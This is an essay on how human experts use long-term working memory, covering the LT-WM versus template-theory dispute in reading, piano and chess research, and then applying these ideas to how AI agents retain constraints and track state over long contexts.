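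Interruptions in the middle of sentences on unfamiliar subjects caused the longest delays, as the theory predicts. The delay of 0.41 seconds also matches the time for one retrieval. But arithmetic after each sentence of a familiar text delayed reading by a full second, even though the reader should have needed only one retrieval there too. Switching from arithmetic back to reading may account for part of the difference, though Glanzer and colleagues had found that switching was not the main cause of the delays in their own experiments. The students recalled about 24% of the ideas in a paragraph wherever the interruptions came.

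Ledoux and Gordon tested another consequence of the theory, that similar texts should interfere with each other if readers keep both in long-term memory. If readers instead stored the exact wording, there would be no reason for similarity to matter. The researchers had 128 students read pairs of four-sentence passages, either one after the other or with the sentences alternating. Some pairs were two stories or two pieces of history, and others had one of each.

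Alternating between passages slowed students' reading of the first sentence of the second passage by 44 to 52 milliseconds per word when the passages were of the same type, and by only 17 or 18 when they differed. This supports the theory, but similarity made no difference to reading speed when students returned to a passage they had already begun, where Ledoux and Gordon had also expected it to slow them. In one of the two experiments, alternating also lowered accuracy on the first of two true-or-false questions by about three percentage points on average.

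### Questions about the whole passage

Foroughi, Werner and colleagues (2015), in *Interruptions Disrupt Reading Comprehension*, objected that the earlier tests hardly measured comprehension, because readers could answer each question from a single line. For example, Glanzer and colleagues asked for one ingredient of the poisonous compounds on Jupiter, and the passage said it was hydrogen. A reader might recognise the right answer without understanding how the parts of the passage were connected.

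Foroughi and colleagues instead used passages from the SAT, an American college entrance test, with questions on topics such as the author's attitude and what the passage implied. Each of 24 students read four passages of four paragraphs. In two of the passages, the students did 15 seconds of mathematics between paragraphs. On average, they answered 10.8 of 16 questions correctly on the uninterrupted passages and 9.04 on the interrupted ones, and no student did better with interruptions.

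In another experiment, 24 new students answered both kinds of question. Interruptions lowered their average score on the comprehension questions from 5.42 out of 8 to 4.38. Their score on questions that only required them to recognise something from the text hardly changed, from 6.50 to 6.46. The old results were therefore correct for the kind of question that Glanzer and colleagues asked.

Ericsson and Kintsch wrote that a reader could be away from a text for more than 30 seconds with no observable loss of comprehension. Foroughi and colleagues found a loss after interruptions half that long in every experiment, so the prediction was wrong as stated. In a 2016 study, Foroughi and two colleagues took readers' working memory capacity into account. Delaney sums up the two papers as showing that longer, demanding interruptions reduce accuracy, at least for people with low working memory capacity.

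Delaney replies that interruptions can affect LT-WM, but that the surprise was always how much survives them. He notes that chess players also show small but reliable losses after long and demanding interruptions. Students in the 2015 experiments still gave more than 80% as many correct answers with interruptions as without, which partly supports him. But some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If all the questions had five options, as the published examples do, and students guessed whenever they didn't know, then they knew the answers to about 59% of the questions on uninterrupted passages and 46% on interrupted ones, a drop of almost a quarter.

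The last of the three experiments is harder to explain with a purely temporary store. Another 24 students each read some passages without interruptions, some with interruptions, and some with a 15-second blank screen before each interruption. They averaged 5.63 on the comprehension questions without interruptions, 4.54 with interruptions but no pause, and 5.58 when the pause came first. The mathematics was as demanding as before, so it should have lowered scores just as much after a pause if the readers had still depended on keeping the text active.

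Foroughi and colleagues suggest that the pause let readers finish working out what they had read, leaving nothing for the interruption to disrupt. They also consider that readers may have used the pause to form a kind of mental bookmark. In either case, readers had something after the pause that could last through 15 seconds of arithmetic, as LT-WM theory requires. The theory seems to have been wrong about how soon they have it. Ericsson and Kintsch assumed that adults reading at a normal pace have stored what they need by the end of a paragraph, but readers evidently needed more time to do so for questions about the whole passage. Foroughi and colleagues describe earlier work that found a similar limit for simple facts, with interruptions harming recognition when people had to read very fast.

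### Working memory capacity

Ericsson and Kintsch also had to explain why some people understand texts better than others. Psychologists often measure working memory capacity with complex span tests, in which people try to remember items while doing another task. By 1995, psychologists knew that one of these tests, reading span, predicted how well people understood what they read. Some concluded that good readers have more working memory capacity. Ericsson and Kintsch thought that good readers have the same capacity but use it better because they have practiced reading more.

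Later research supports part of this. Delaney cites evidence that people who read more have larger vocabularies and more general knowledge, even after controlling for working memory capacity. But span tests that involve very little reading also predict comprehension. Practice at reading can't explain that, so the claim that all differences in people's working memory capacity come from practice no longer looks right.

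What capacity contributes is less clear. In a study by McVay and Kane, mind wandering accounted for the entire link between capacity and reading. Delaney considers this compatible with LT-WM, because people whose minds wander are not storing the text, and those who attend to it may all store it quickly. Other studies link capacity to the ability to find things in long-term memory, for instance by narrowing the search to recent items. Spillers (2017), in *A Latent Variable Analysis of Working Memory and Reading Comprehension*, notes evidence that this ability may matter as much to comprehension as control of attention does.

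If so, capacity and LT-WM are partly measures of the same thing, and the two theories are less opposed than they seemed in 1995. Ericsson and Kintsch had already accepted that a reader needs enough short-term capacity to hold the cues. Delaney expects capacity to matter most for people who are still learning a skill, and for experts when interference is greatest, as when they study many chess positions in a row. The claim that experts store their work in long-term memory and return to it through cues still holds, but a person's general capacity probably affects how well they do it.

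### A pianist learns the Italian Concerto

A reader builds a retrieval structure in seconds, and experimenters can only infer it from delays and mistakes. A concert pianist's months of practice, by contrast, leave a record of how she organises a piece. *Practicing Perfection* (Chaffin and Imreh, 2002) analyses such a record. Gabriela Imreh, who was both the pianist and one of the two researchers, filmed her practice while learning a piece for a CD recording. The piece was the Presto, the last movement of Bach's Italian Concerto, which has 210 bars and lasts three to four minutes. She spent about 33 hours on it, in 57 sessions over ten months.

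Pianists can play largely from motor and auditory memory, with each movement and sound leading to the next, but experienced performers usually avoid relying on it. One reason is that a passage may begin exactly as it did earlier in the piece and then continue differently, at a point that Chaffin and Imreh call a switch. Because the notes before a switch are the same each time, they cue both continuations, which interfere with each other. The pianist has to know where she is in the piece to choose the right one. Imreh said her fingers could already play the notes: "The practice I needed was in my head."

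The pianist kept track of her place through the form of the piece. The movement divides into sections, each built on a theme, and some sections divide into subsections. The next level down consists of phrases that each express a feeling, such as surprise or gaiety. The lowest level consists of the switches and the details she still had to think about while playing, such as an awkward fingering or an important change of loudness. Chaffin and Imreh call the feelings and details she attended to in performance her performance cues.

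The composer supplied the upper levels of this hierarchy, and Imreh added the performance cues during practice. Like SF, she had a set of places to go through in order, but hers came from the piece itself and worked only for that piece.

To check her description, Chaffin and Imreh counted how often she started, stopped and repeated each bar in 42 of the practice sessions, and compared the counts with the features she had marked on the score. Throughout the ten months, she started and stopped more often at section boundaries than elsewhere. She also stopped more often at switches when she was first memorising the piece, and again when she decided to play it faster. In the weeks before a recital, she repeated bars containing details of technique or interpretation more than other bars, as parts of longer passages. This let her practise recalling the cues at performance speed.

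The features she marked, together with the number of notes in each bar, explained only 17% to 40% of the variation in these counts. Her first attempts to play from memory are more direct evidence. Her three recorded attempts took 5:01, 5:53 and 4:13, when the tempo she was aiming for would have taken a little over three and a half minutes. She hesitated mostly at performance cues and towards the ends of sections, where she had to remember what came next. Bars with difficult fingering were no slower than others unless she also had to think about them in performance. The CD recording took 3:04, one second more than its tempo required, and the pauses at the cues had disappeared. Like SF, she had practised retrieval until it was fast enough for the task.

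Twenty-seven months after the recording, Chaffin asked the pianist without warning to write out the first page, which has 32 bars in six sections. She correctly recalled 97% of the first bars of sections, 90% of the second bars, 87% of the third and 69% of the fourth, but 28% of later bars. Her recall also declined with distance from each expressive cue. She evidently reached the music through the beginnings of sections and phrases, and each bar then helped her remember the next.

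Bars with details of technique showed no such pattern, and the pianist recalled them less well than other bars. Chaffin and Imreh suggest that attending to one finger had left her less attention for the rest of the bar. An expressive cue, by contrast, stood for a whole phrase and brought back its notes.

A pianist who relies on each movement to cue the next has no way to restart if the sequence breaks. Imreh could use the hierarchy to work out where she was and continue from there, or to get back to the right section if she took a wrong turn at a switch. The beginnings of sections would be natural places to restart, because she remembered them best and had often started from them in practice.

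Chaffin and Imreh did not test recovery by making the pianist lose her place, so this part of their account rests on her experience as a performer and on inferences from her practice record. The evidence also comes from one pianist, who knew what the study was about and marked most of the cues about three months after her final performance. But she could hardly have planned her hesitations in the early attempts or prepared for a memory test she didn't expect.

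## Chess masters and the dispute over how expert memory works

Imreh memorised the Presto deliberately, over months. Strong chess players can remember a position after looking at it for a few seconds, though few of them ever set out to train their memories. Ericsson and Kintsch thought chess provided some of the best evidence for LT-WM, but their critics think it counts against the theory.

### Five seconds at the board

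In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how strong and weak chess players choose their moves. He found that masters considered about as many moves as weaker players did, but better ones. The clearest difference was in memory. Masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, which weaker players could not do.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. (Chase later studied SF.) Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces left. Chase and Simon made the others by moving the pieces of a real position to random squares.

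On the real positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random positions, all three did worse than the beginner had done on the real ones, and the master had no advantage. His general memory was evidently no better than anyone else's. He also wasn't just remembering games he had studied, because in a later set of nine positions he recalled the four he recognised hardly better than the other five, at 83% against 79%.

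Chase and Simon explained the results with chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces, such as a king behind a row of pawns. If short-term memory has room for about five chunks, a master can remember more than 20 pieces by seeing them in groups of four or five. On this account, short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the arrangement of its pieces is already in long-term memory from years of play.

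To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they had the players copy positions in plain view and recorded each glance back at the original. After each glance, players usually placed pieces less than two seconds apart. In the memory test, pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to stand side by side, share a colour or defend one another. After longer pauses, these relations occurred at rates much closer to chance. The pattern was similar for all three players, so the beginner seems to have looked for the same kinds of relation as the master but known fewer and smaller groups.

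Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, describes the limits that this chunking theory sets for people at every skill level. Short-term memory holds about seven chunks. Learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so in five seconds a master can only recognise chunks learned earlier. The chunks also bring plausible moves and plans to mind, which would explain why masters find good moves without searching further than other players.

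### Evidence for long-term memory

In 1976 Neil Charness gave chess players a distracting task between seeing a position and recalling it, and their scores fell only slightly. If they had held the position as a few labels in short-term memory, as the original model proposed, the task should have erased them. Frey and Adesman found the same that year, and also that players could remember more than one position at a time. Simon later accepted that parts of the model were wrong, and *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, which he wrote with Fernand Gobet, cites these results among the reasons.

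Ericsson describes a more detailed test of PS, a player rated just below master. PS followed a game from moves shown one at a time on a screen, without seeing a board. After about 40 moves, counting White's and Black's separately, the experimenters named the 64 squares in random order and asked what stood on each. He was right more than 95% of the time and took about two seconds per square, one second longer than when he could see the board.

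PS then memorised two positions. He took an average of 2.4 seconds to answer when the questions switched between the boards at random, but soon needed only a little over a second when they stayed on one board. Ericsson concludes that PS had attached the pieces to cues for their squares, and that these cues gave access to only one board at a time. PS seems to have checked the squares one by one rather than read them from a mental picture. With a board in view, he counted the pieces in a row faster than those in a block of four squares, but from memory he was slower with the row, which has eight squares.

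### Cues or slots

These findings left psychologists looking for an explanation of how players store a position in long-term memory within seconds. The theory of long-term working memory (LT-WM) attributes this to a learned skill. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that strong players have a retrieval structure matching the 64 squares of the board. In their account, players link the pieces to these squares, to each other, and to what they know about chess.

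Gobet and Simon's template theory, published in 1996, keeps the chunks of the older theory and adds that chunks which recur often in play and study grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of perhaps 12 pieces and slots for details that vary from game to game. Learning a new chunk still takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a fraction of a second.

Suppose a master has five seconds to look at a 25-piece position from the King's Indian Defence, a common opening. Black's king is near the corner with a bishop in front of it, and the two sides' pawns block each other in the centre.

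According to LT-WM, the master picks out what matters for play, such as the bishop's role in guarding the king, and connects it with the knowledge that Black usually attacks on that side of the board. The master also associates pieces with cues for their squares. A minute later, when considering a knight move to f5, the master can use f5 as a cue to recall whether another piece is already there.

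According to template theory, the master first recognises the position. A rapid series of unconscious tests, such as whether there is a bishop on g7, leads to a King's Indian template. This template might already contain both kings, Black's bishop and nine pawns on their usual squares, so the master has nothing new to learn about those 12 pieces. It also has slots for details that vary, such as where White has put a knight, and includes the usual plans. The master may recognise some of the remaining pieces as separate chunks and miss others. Short-term memory has to hold only about three labels.

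| | LT-WM | Template theory |
|---|---|---|
| What practice builds | Skill in choosing and attaching cues | Large patterns with slots |
| When the player can use it | As soon as the position appears | After recognising the pattern |
| Random positions | Cues for the squares still work, but few meaningful connections are available | The player recognises no template, only small chunks |
| Several boards | Cues for the squares reach one board at a time, and the others depend on other connections | One template per board, up to about four |

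A slot differs from a cue in that it is a blank that accepts only one kind of content, such as a digit or a chess piece. Delaney points out that a retrieval structure in LT-WM has no slots, and that its cues identify a particular group of digits only in combination with other cues, such as how recently the person heard the group.

### A program that recalls digits

Template theory runs as a computer program built on EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), which Edward Feigenbaum first wrote in 1959. Richman and colleagues used a related version, EPAM IV, to simulate DD's digit recall, and their work shows how much detail a theory must specify before anyone can run it as a program.

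EPAM IV recognises a group of digits by putting it through a branching series of tests that take 10 milliseconds each. A four-digit group starting with 464, for example, is recognised as a ten-mile time of 46 minutes and forty-odd seconds. Adding a new group to this network takes about eight seconds, which is far too long when the digits arrive at one per second. The program therefore also has DD's tree of places, with an empty slot for each digit. It takes 100 milliseconds to pick up a digit from a brief store of recent sounds and 200 to put it in a slot, leaving 700 milliseconds of each second for finding running times and checking for patterns, such as a group that reads the same in both directions.

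The slots are fast, but the program loses a quarter of what it puts in them, so it can't match DD's recall with slots alone. DD recalled lists of 100 digits, or about 30 groups, correctly half the time. To do the same, the program has to recover each group with a probability of about 0.977, since 0.977³⁰ is about 0.5.

But suppose each group had three independent records and any one of them was enough to restore it. The chance of losing all three would be 0.25³, or 1.6%, so the program would recover 98.4% of groups. The actual records are the digits in the slots, the running time or age, and any patterns. These are often incomplete, so the calculation is only approximate, but it shows why DD could not have relied on the tree of places alone.

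Richman and colleagues ran the program twice through all 865 of DD's practice sessions. For about the first 500, its digit span rose at about the same rate as DD's. DD then stayed at around 80 digits for more than a year, a plateau that nothing in the program accounts for. During this period, one run climbed to about 100 and the other levelled off, apparently by chance. The researchers suggest that DD may have had trouble once his tree needed more than four branches at the top.

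The program also paused in the same places as DD when it recited a list, with a correlation of 0.93 between their pauses. The correlation rose to 0.96 after the researchers redrew the tree to fit DD's pauses, so the higher figure is a weaker test. On lists of more than 100 digits, the program rehearsed much too quickly, taking 91 seconds while DD took 190. It also recalled every group at the end of a session, whereas DD missed 8%.

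The researchers chose the 25% loss partly because it fitted DD's progress. With a 30% loss, the program might never have reached 100 digits. They also had some separate evidence for the figure. DD failed to report 23.6% of the patterns that the program found in the same lists, though he may not have noticed some of them. Since every step has a stated time and failure rate, anyone can see where the simulation departs from DD and which assumption might be at fault.

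### The case against LT-WM

Gobet thinks LT-WM is too loose to test in this way, partly because Ericsson and Kintsch use "retrieval structure" for three things: SF's tree of places, the short-lived structure that a reader builds for each text, and the reader's background knowledge. Evidence that SF could rely on his tree therefore doesn't show that readers or chess players have anything like it. Gobet accepts the account of SF and JC, who were deliberately trying to remember more, but he doubts that it extends to experts who were not.

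Random chess positions are a good test of whether masters use a mental board, because such a board should be able to hold any piece on any square. Even after studying a random position for a minute, masters recall no more than about 70% of it. When Pertti Saariluoma read random positions aloud at one piece every two seconds, masters recalled no more than about 60% of a position. When he read out four random positions in a row, they recalled about 10% of each, compared with about 60% for positions from real games. SF's digits were random too, but he could recode almost any group of them as something familiar.

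Chess players who see or hear a position one piece at a time also recall it better when the pieces arrive in natural groups than when they arrive column by column or at random. JC, by contrast, remembered dinner orders equally well whichever customer spoke first. Ericsson and Kintsch had treated experts' ability to cope with scrambled information as the strongest evidence for retrieval structures.

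In another of Saariluoma's experiments, masters listened to 30 moves and then said where the pieces were. They got more than 90% right when the moves came from a real game or were random but legal, but only about 20% when the moves could break the rules. Illegal moves should make little difference to a player who can move pieces on a mental board, but they would make recall worse for one who depends on familiar patterns, because they destroy those patterns sooner than legal ones do.

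Ericsson and Kintsch's account is compatible with some of these failures. They wrote that experts could recall a dictated position perfectly if "the presentation rate had been slow enough", but they didn't specify how slow that was, how long it takes to attach a cue, or what the levels above the single squares contain.

Gobet considers two ways to fill the gap. If masters attach pieces to squares one at a time, they must store 25 pieces in five seconds, or one every 200 milliseconds. EPAM IV fills its slots at that speed, so the rate may be possible. But then masters should also do well on random positions, and they recall an average of 5.5 pieces out of 25 after a short look. If masters instead attach whole patterns, the patterns already explain their recall and the mental board adds nothing. Gobet grants that players' quick access to single squares supports LT-WM. PS could name the pieces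 with 96% accuracy even after a five-second look.

To see what the theory predicts, Gobet (2000), in *Long-Term Working Memory*, wrote a program that follows Ericsson and Kintsch's description and gave it Saariluoma's dictation task. The program knows about 100,000 chunks from masters' games. For each piece it hears, it goes through four steps:

1. It adds the piece to a rehearsal loop that holds three pieces.
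2. It tries to attach the piece to its square on the mental board, and succeeds with probability p.
3. It looks for a familiar chunk among this piece and those stored within two squares of it, and attaches any chunk it finds, again with probability p.
4. It tries to join that chunk to the largest one already on the board, and succeeds with probability e, or less if the chunk is small.

In two experiments, Saariluoma's skilled players recalled 91% and 82% of real positions, and 62% and 57% of random ones. With p set to 1, the program recalled both kinds perfectly. Many settings gave realistic scores for real positions, but only settings with p at 0.4 or lower did so for random ones. When Gobet varied p and e between 0 and 1, the predictions for random positions covered about half of all possible scores, even excluding settings where either was zero, so almost any plausible result would have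 been consistent with some version of the theory.

The simulation is less damaging to LT-WM than it looks, because Gobet had to make several arbitrary choices, and he acknowledges that only some of the possible programs would match what Ericsson and Kintsch intended. EPAM IV is also sensitive to its forgetting rate, but Richman and colleagues had to choose one rate for all of DD's training, while LT-WM's supporters had not specified any.

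### Ericsson and Kintsch's reply

Ericsson and Kintsch replied in the same journal that Gobet had missed basic differences between their retrieval structures and EPAM IV's. In their theory, attaching an item to a cue and connecting it with existing knowledge are two kinds of association within one memory, not separate mechanisms. In his answer, *Retrieval structures and schemata* (2000), Gobet agreed that the two work on the same memory, but he noted that the 1995 paper had described mental abacus calculation as using a retrieval structure alone.

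Ericsson and Kintsch also said that template theory covers only memory for positions, while LT-WM is about choosing moves, so the two can't be compared directly. Gobet pointed to a model based on templates that predicts how widely and deeply players search, although it can't play chess. He added that LT-WM has no account of search. Ericsson and Kintsch also objected that the match between EPAM IV's results and DD's doesn't prove that DD used the same mechanism. Gobet replied that the simulation at least shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce those results, which no informal description can do.

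In the most important part of their reply, Ericsson and Kintsch said that their 1995 paper had left out studies of experts' memory unless superior memory defined the expertise. Chess players and doctors are experts because of the moves they choose and the diagnoses they make, so on this reading LT-WM isn't supposed to explain their scores in memory experiments, and those scores don't test it.

This would also answer an objection that Vicente and Wang made in 1998. The 1995 paper had cited doctors' ability to recall the facts of a case they heard in scrambled order. Vicente and Wang pointed to an experiment by Coughlin and Patel in which scrambling lowered doctors' recall when the order of the symptoms mattered for the diagnosis. If doctors' recall is outside the theory, that result can't refute it, but the scrambled cases that doctors did recall can't support it either. Ericsson and Kintsch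 could instead have kept medicine within the theory and argued that scrambling removes part of the meaning doctors use to store a case. That explanation is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that experts can put each fact in its place whatever the order.

Medicine raises a further problem, because in several studies people midway through medical training recalled more of a case than experienced doctors did. Ericsson and Kintsch attribute this to experts' focus on abstract information. Gobet objects that doctors would need the details to choose between possible diagnoses, which LT-WM is supposed to help them do. The experts in these studies were also usually older, which could have lowered their recall.

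### A novice with a master's recall

Ericsson and Harris taught a student, whom Ericsson calls BB, to memorise chess positions, and her results complicate every side's account of expert memory. At the start she knew only the names of the pieces and how they move. In each of 43 one-hour sessions, she saw about ten positions for five seconds each and tried to rebuild them. Her recall rose from 18% of the pieces to 67%, about the level of Chase and Simon's master, although by one estimate a master's knowledge takes 10,000 hours to acquire.

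BB's results resembled a master's in other ways. Her recall of random positions stayed between 12% and 17% throughout. Counting backwards in threes before she rebuilt a position made no significant difference, so she too must have been using long-term memory. She found about four familiar patterns in each position, averaging four pieces per pattern, which is close to Chase and Simon's estimate for masters.

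The patterns were different. BB looked for pieces still on their starting squares, diagonal lines of pawns, and a shape she called a candlestick. She did not use which pieces attacked or defended others, which helps explain why what she stored didn't help her play.

Ericsson and Kintsch used her case to question whether memory for positions has much to do with chess skill. Gobet replied that she had learned only a small part of what experts know, since experts also learn templates and connections between patterns and moves. On either account, two people can have the same recall score even if only one of them can use what they remember.

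### Choosing between the theories

The dispute was still unsettled when Delaney reviewed it in 2018. Ericsson and Kintsch's paper had 1,037 citations and Gobet and Simon's had 192, but few researchers were trying to improve either theory. Some papers mentioned both theories without testing one against the other. Delaney thinks experts may use both mechanisms, or a new theory could replace the two existing ones. He wants researchers to turn LT-WM into working models whose predictions they can compare with those of template theory.

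The two sides agree on the main point, that experts can store new information in long-term memory within seconds, but only in their own field. They disagree about how experts do this. Templates explain the chess experiments with random positions and scrambled pieces better than deliberately learned cues do. The cues are a better explanation for SF and JC, because random digits and unpredictable dinner orders contain no large pattern to recognise. PS's quick access to single squares suggests that some chess players also have something like a mental board.

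The two theories suggest different memory designs for an agent such as the one migrating a company's servers, which has to remember never to alter the billing records. A designer who followed LT-WM would train the agent to predict, on receiving the rule, what it will be doing when the rule applies. The agent would file the rule under "changes to billing tables" and "scripts that run on the whole database", and look up those headings before any such step. This could work for an unfamiliar job, but the agent would miss the rule in situations it had not foreseen.

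A designer who followed template theory would give the agent a ready-made outline of a server migration, with a blank for protected tables, and have the agent check that blank before every change. The outline would be quick and dependable for ordinary migrations. But it would have no place for a constraint the designer hadn't thought of, and the agent might apply it to a job that only looked like a migration. Human experts make similar mistakes. Delaney cites a 2008 study in which chess masters' thinking could become trapped by the templates that came to mind when they first looked at a position.

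DD's example suggests that either design should keep the rule in more than one place, so that losing one copy does no harm. BB's example suggests that a designer should be wary of testing the memory by asking the agent to repeat the rule. A better test is to give the agent the script that rewrites every date and see whether it leaves the billing tables alone.

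## Keeping everything in a long context window

If an agent could keep the whole server migration in its context window, the billing rule would stay there word for word, and the agent wouldn't need headings or an outline to find it. Some windows may now be large enough for this. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Google's model has a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. EconoTimes (2026), citing a catalog entry from NEAR AI, gives the same figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the agent would still have to pick out the rule from among a million tokens and apply it correctly at every step of a long job.

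### Attention as recall by cue

Most language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer finds earlier text through a calculation called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers. The query works like a cue, the key determines which queries the token will match, and the value is the information that the token passes on. To process token i, the model compares its query with the key of every token up to that point, and mixes their values according to how well they match:

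score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) × v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing with that length. The second line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The model does this many times in parallel in each of its many layers, so what it retrieves in one layer can shape its queries in the next. When the agent writes a command that mentions billing, the query for that word may match the key for "billing" in the rule, and the rule's values then influence what the agent writes next.

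As in human recall, retrieval depends on how well a cue matches the stored item and on how many other items compete for the same cue. Suppose the one relevant token has an attention score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. The relevant token gets 96% of the attention weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 2% among a million. Its score would have to rise by ln(1,000), or about 7, to restore its share. Real scores vary much more than this, and training can sharpen the matches, but the example shows why a longer window makes retrieval harder even though everything is still in it.

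The differences are at least as large as the similarities. SF reached one group of digits at a time by going down his tree of places, whereas attention compares a query with every key at once and returns a weighted blend of the associated values. The text in the window doesn't fade, but a standard language model can't revise a token's key when a later event makes the token important, because the key depends only on the token and the text before it. SF had a similar problem, and solved it by knowing in advance how he would have to recall the digits. A model can rely only on what it learned in training about the kinds of information that tend to be useful later.

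Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a version of a recall test that Tulving and Michael Watkins ran on people in 1975. The model saw target words in batches of four, each beside a word that either had a related meaning or rhymed with it. It then had to recall each target from two new cues, one related in meaning and one rhyming. For targets it had seen beside a word related in meaning, it succeeded with 49% of the related cues and 11% of the rhyming ones, compared with 52% and 45% for people.

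The model had only four targets to search, so length can hardly have been the problem. It often answered with a word that wasn't on the list but was strongly associated with the cue, which suggests that its general knowledge was overriding the text in its context. The rhyming result may have a simpler explanation, because Chauvet also found that a language model couldn't reliably supply rhymes. Mistral 7B is also far weaker than the models that now run long tasks.

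### Finding text among a million tokens

Early long-context models had trouble even with simple lookup. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answered questions better when the relevant text was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle. In 2025, Mai and Attia still warned in *HELM Long Context* that a model that accepts long inputs may not use them well. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of that period, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving stored text, so it had a commercial interest in this result, but later tests had similar results for everything except lookup.

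Lookup itself has improved very quickly. In the simplest test, called a needle in a haystack, the model has to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. In a harder test, MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the reply to one of them, say the sixth. All eight match the question's wording, so the model also has to use their order to find the right one.

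According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), in March Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the eight-request version at a million tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens. In the same range, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, both from later in the year. On inputs half as long, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. On tests like these, the best models now rarely forget the middle of a long text.

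Scores fall when the model has to use one answer to find the next. In the GraphWalks test, the model gets a long list of links between points. It has to find either the points that link directly to a given point or the points it can reach from there in a certain number of steps. According to Anthropic figures reported by Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links at a million tokens, but 79.4 on the questions that require several steps. At 256,000 tokens, it scored 91.1 on the questions with several steps.

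These tests also specify what the model should look for. The billing rule is harder to find, because a step about date formats may share no words with it. To connect the two, the model has to infer that "every date in the database" includes invoice dates. Chauvet's cues were similar, since a related word that was not on the list had to prompt recall of the target.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The commercial models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's performance still collapsed as the tasks got harder.

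### Working out how things stand now

Late in the migration, the agent needs to know which servers it has already moved and which of the engineer's instructions still apply. Even if the window contains every relevant event, the agent may have to infer the answer from them. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability state tracking and measures it separately from recall.

One of their tasks is the game of balls under cups. The model reads where the balls start, then a long series of swaps, and has to say where the balls end up. Other tasks involve piles of coins, or buy and sell orders in a market. In a more realistic task, the model sees some code files and a series of edits, and has to reproduce a few lines of the final version. The amount to keep track of stays small however long the input gets, and a patient person could get every answer right, but a single missed swap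 can make the final answer wrong.

At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models scored nearly perfectly on recall. On the cups, coins and market orders, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing, and sometimes did worse. Across all the models in the study, recall held fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while state tracking declined smoothly.

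Yen and colleagues also tested whether models could learn patterns from a long record, such as how a particular chess player tends to move. The stronger models improved at first, but their scores fell as the record grew longer, even though more examples should make the patterns easier to learn. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, found that the answer in two market examples was the last number in the data and applied this as a general rule, without using the rest of the input. An agent could make the same mistake about an engineer's preferences after seeing two decisions that happened to agree.

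The state-tracking results probably understate what an agent can do in practice. The researchers told the models not to solve these tasks with code, but an agent with tools could write a short program to follow the cups. It could also list the tables in the database to see which ones it had converted. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might do better too. But Yen and colleagues point out that many real situations are too unstructured for a program, and an agent can't run a command to find out which informal requests in a long conversation still stand.

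### A running total

State tracking can fail even on short inputs, where finding the text is easy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied why models that solve hard problems fail at simple tasks when the tasks are made long. They suspected that the models knew what to do but made mistakes in doing it, whereas some researchers had concluded that the models couldn't really reason. They therefore designed a task that gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs.

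The model first sees the knowledge, a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives the plan, which is one or more of these words, then looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. In one example, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. The next two words, "doubt" at −64 and "cable" at −32, bring it to −39.

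The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. By the fifteenth turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its 100 runs. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, though the task doesn't require the extra knowledge a larger model might have.

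The models could do each part of the step by itself, looking up a number or adding two numbers, almost perfectly over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. As with untrained people on the digit span task, the difficulty came from keeping track of one result while working on the next. But the models didn't have to hold that result in memory, because their last answer was still in the window.

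### How accuracy per step limits length

Sinha and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how small errors limit long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that it can't correct them. It completes H steps with probability p × p × … × p, or p^H. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so:

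H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)). At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

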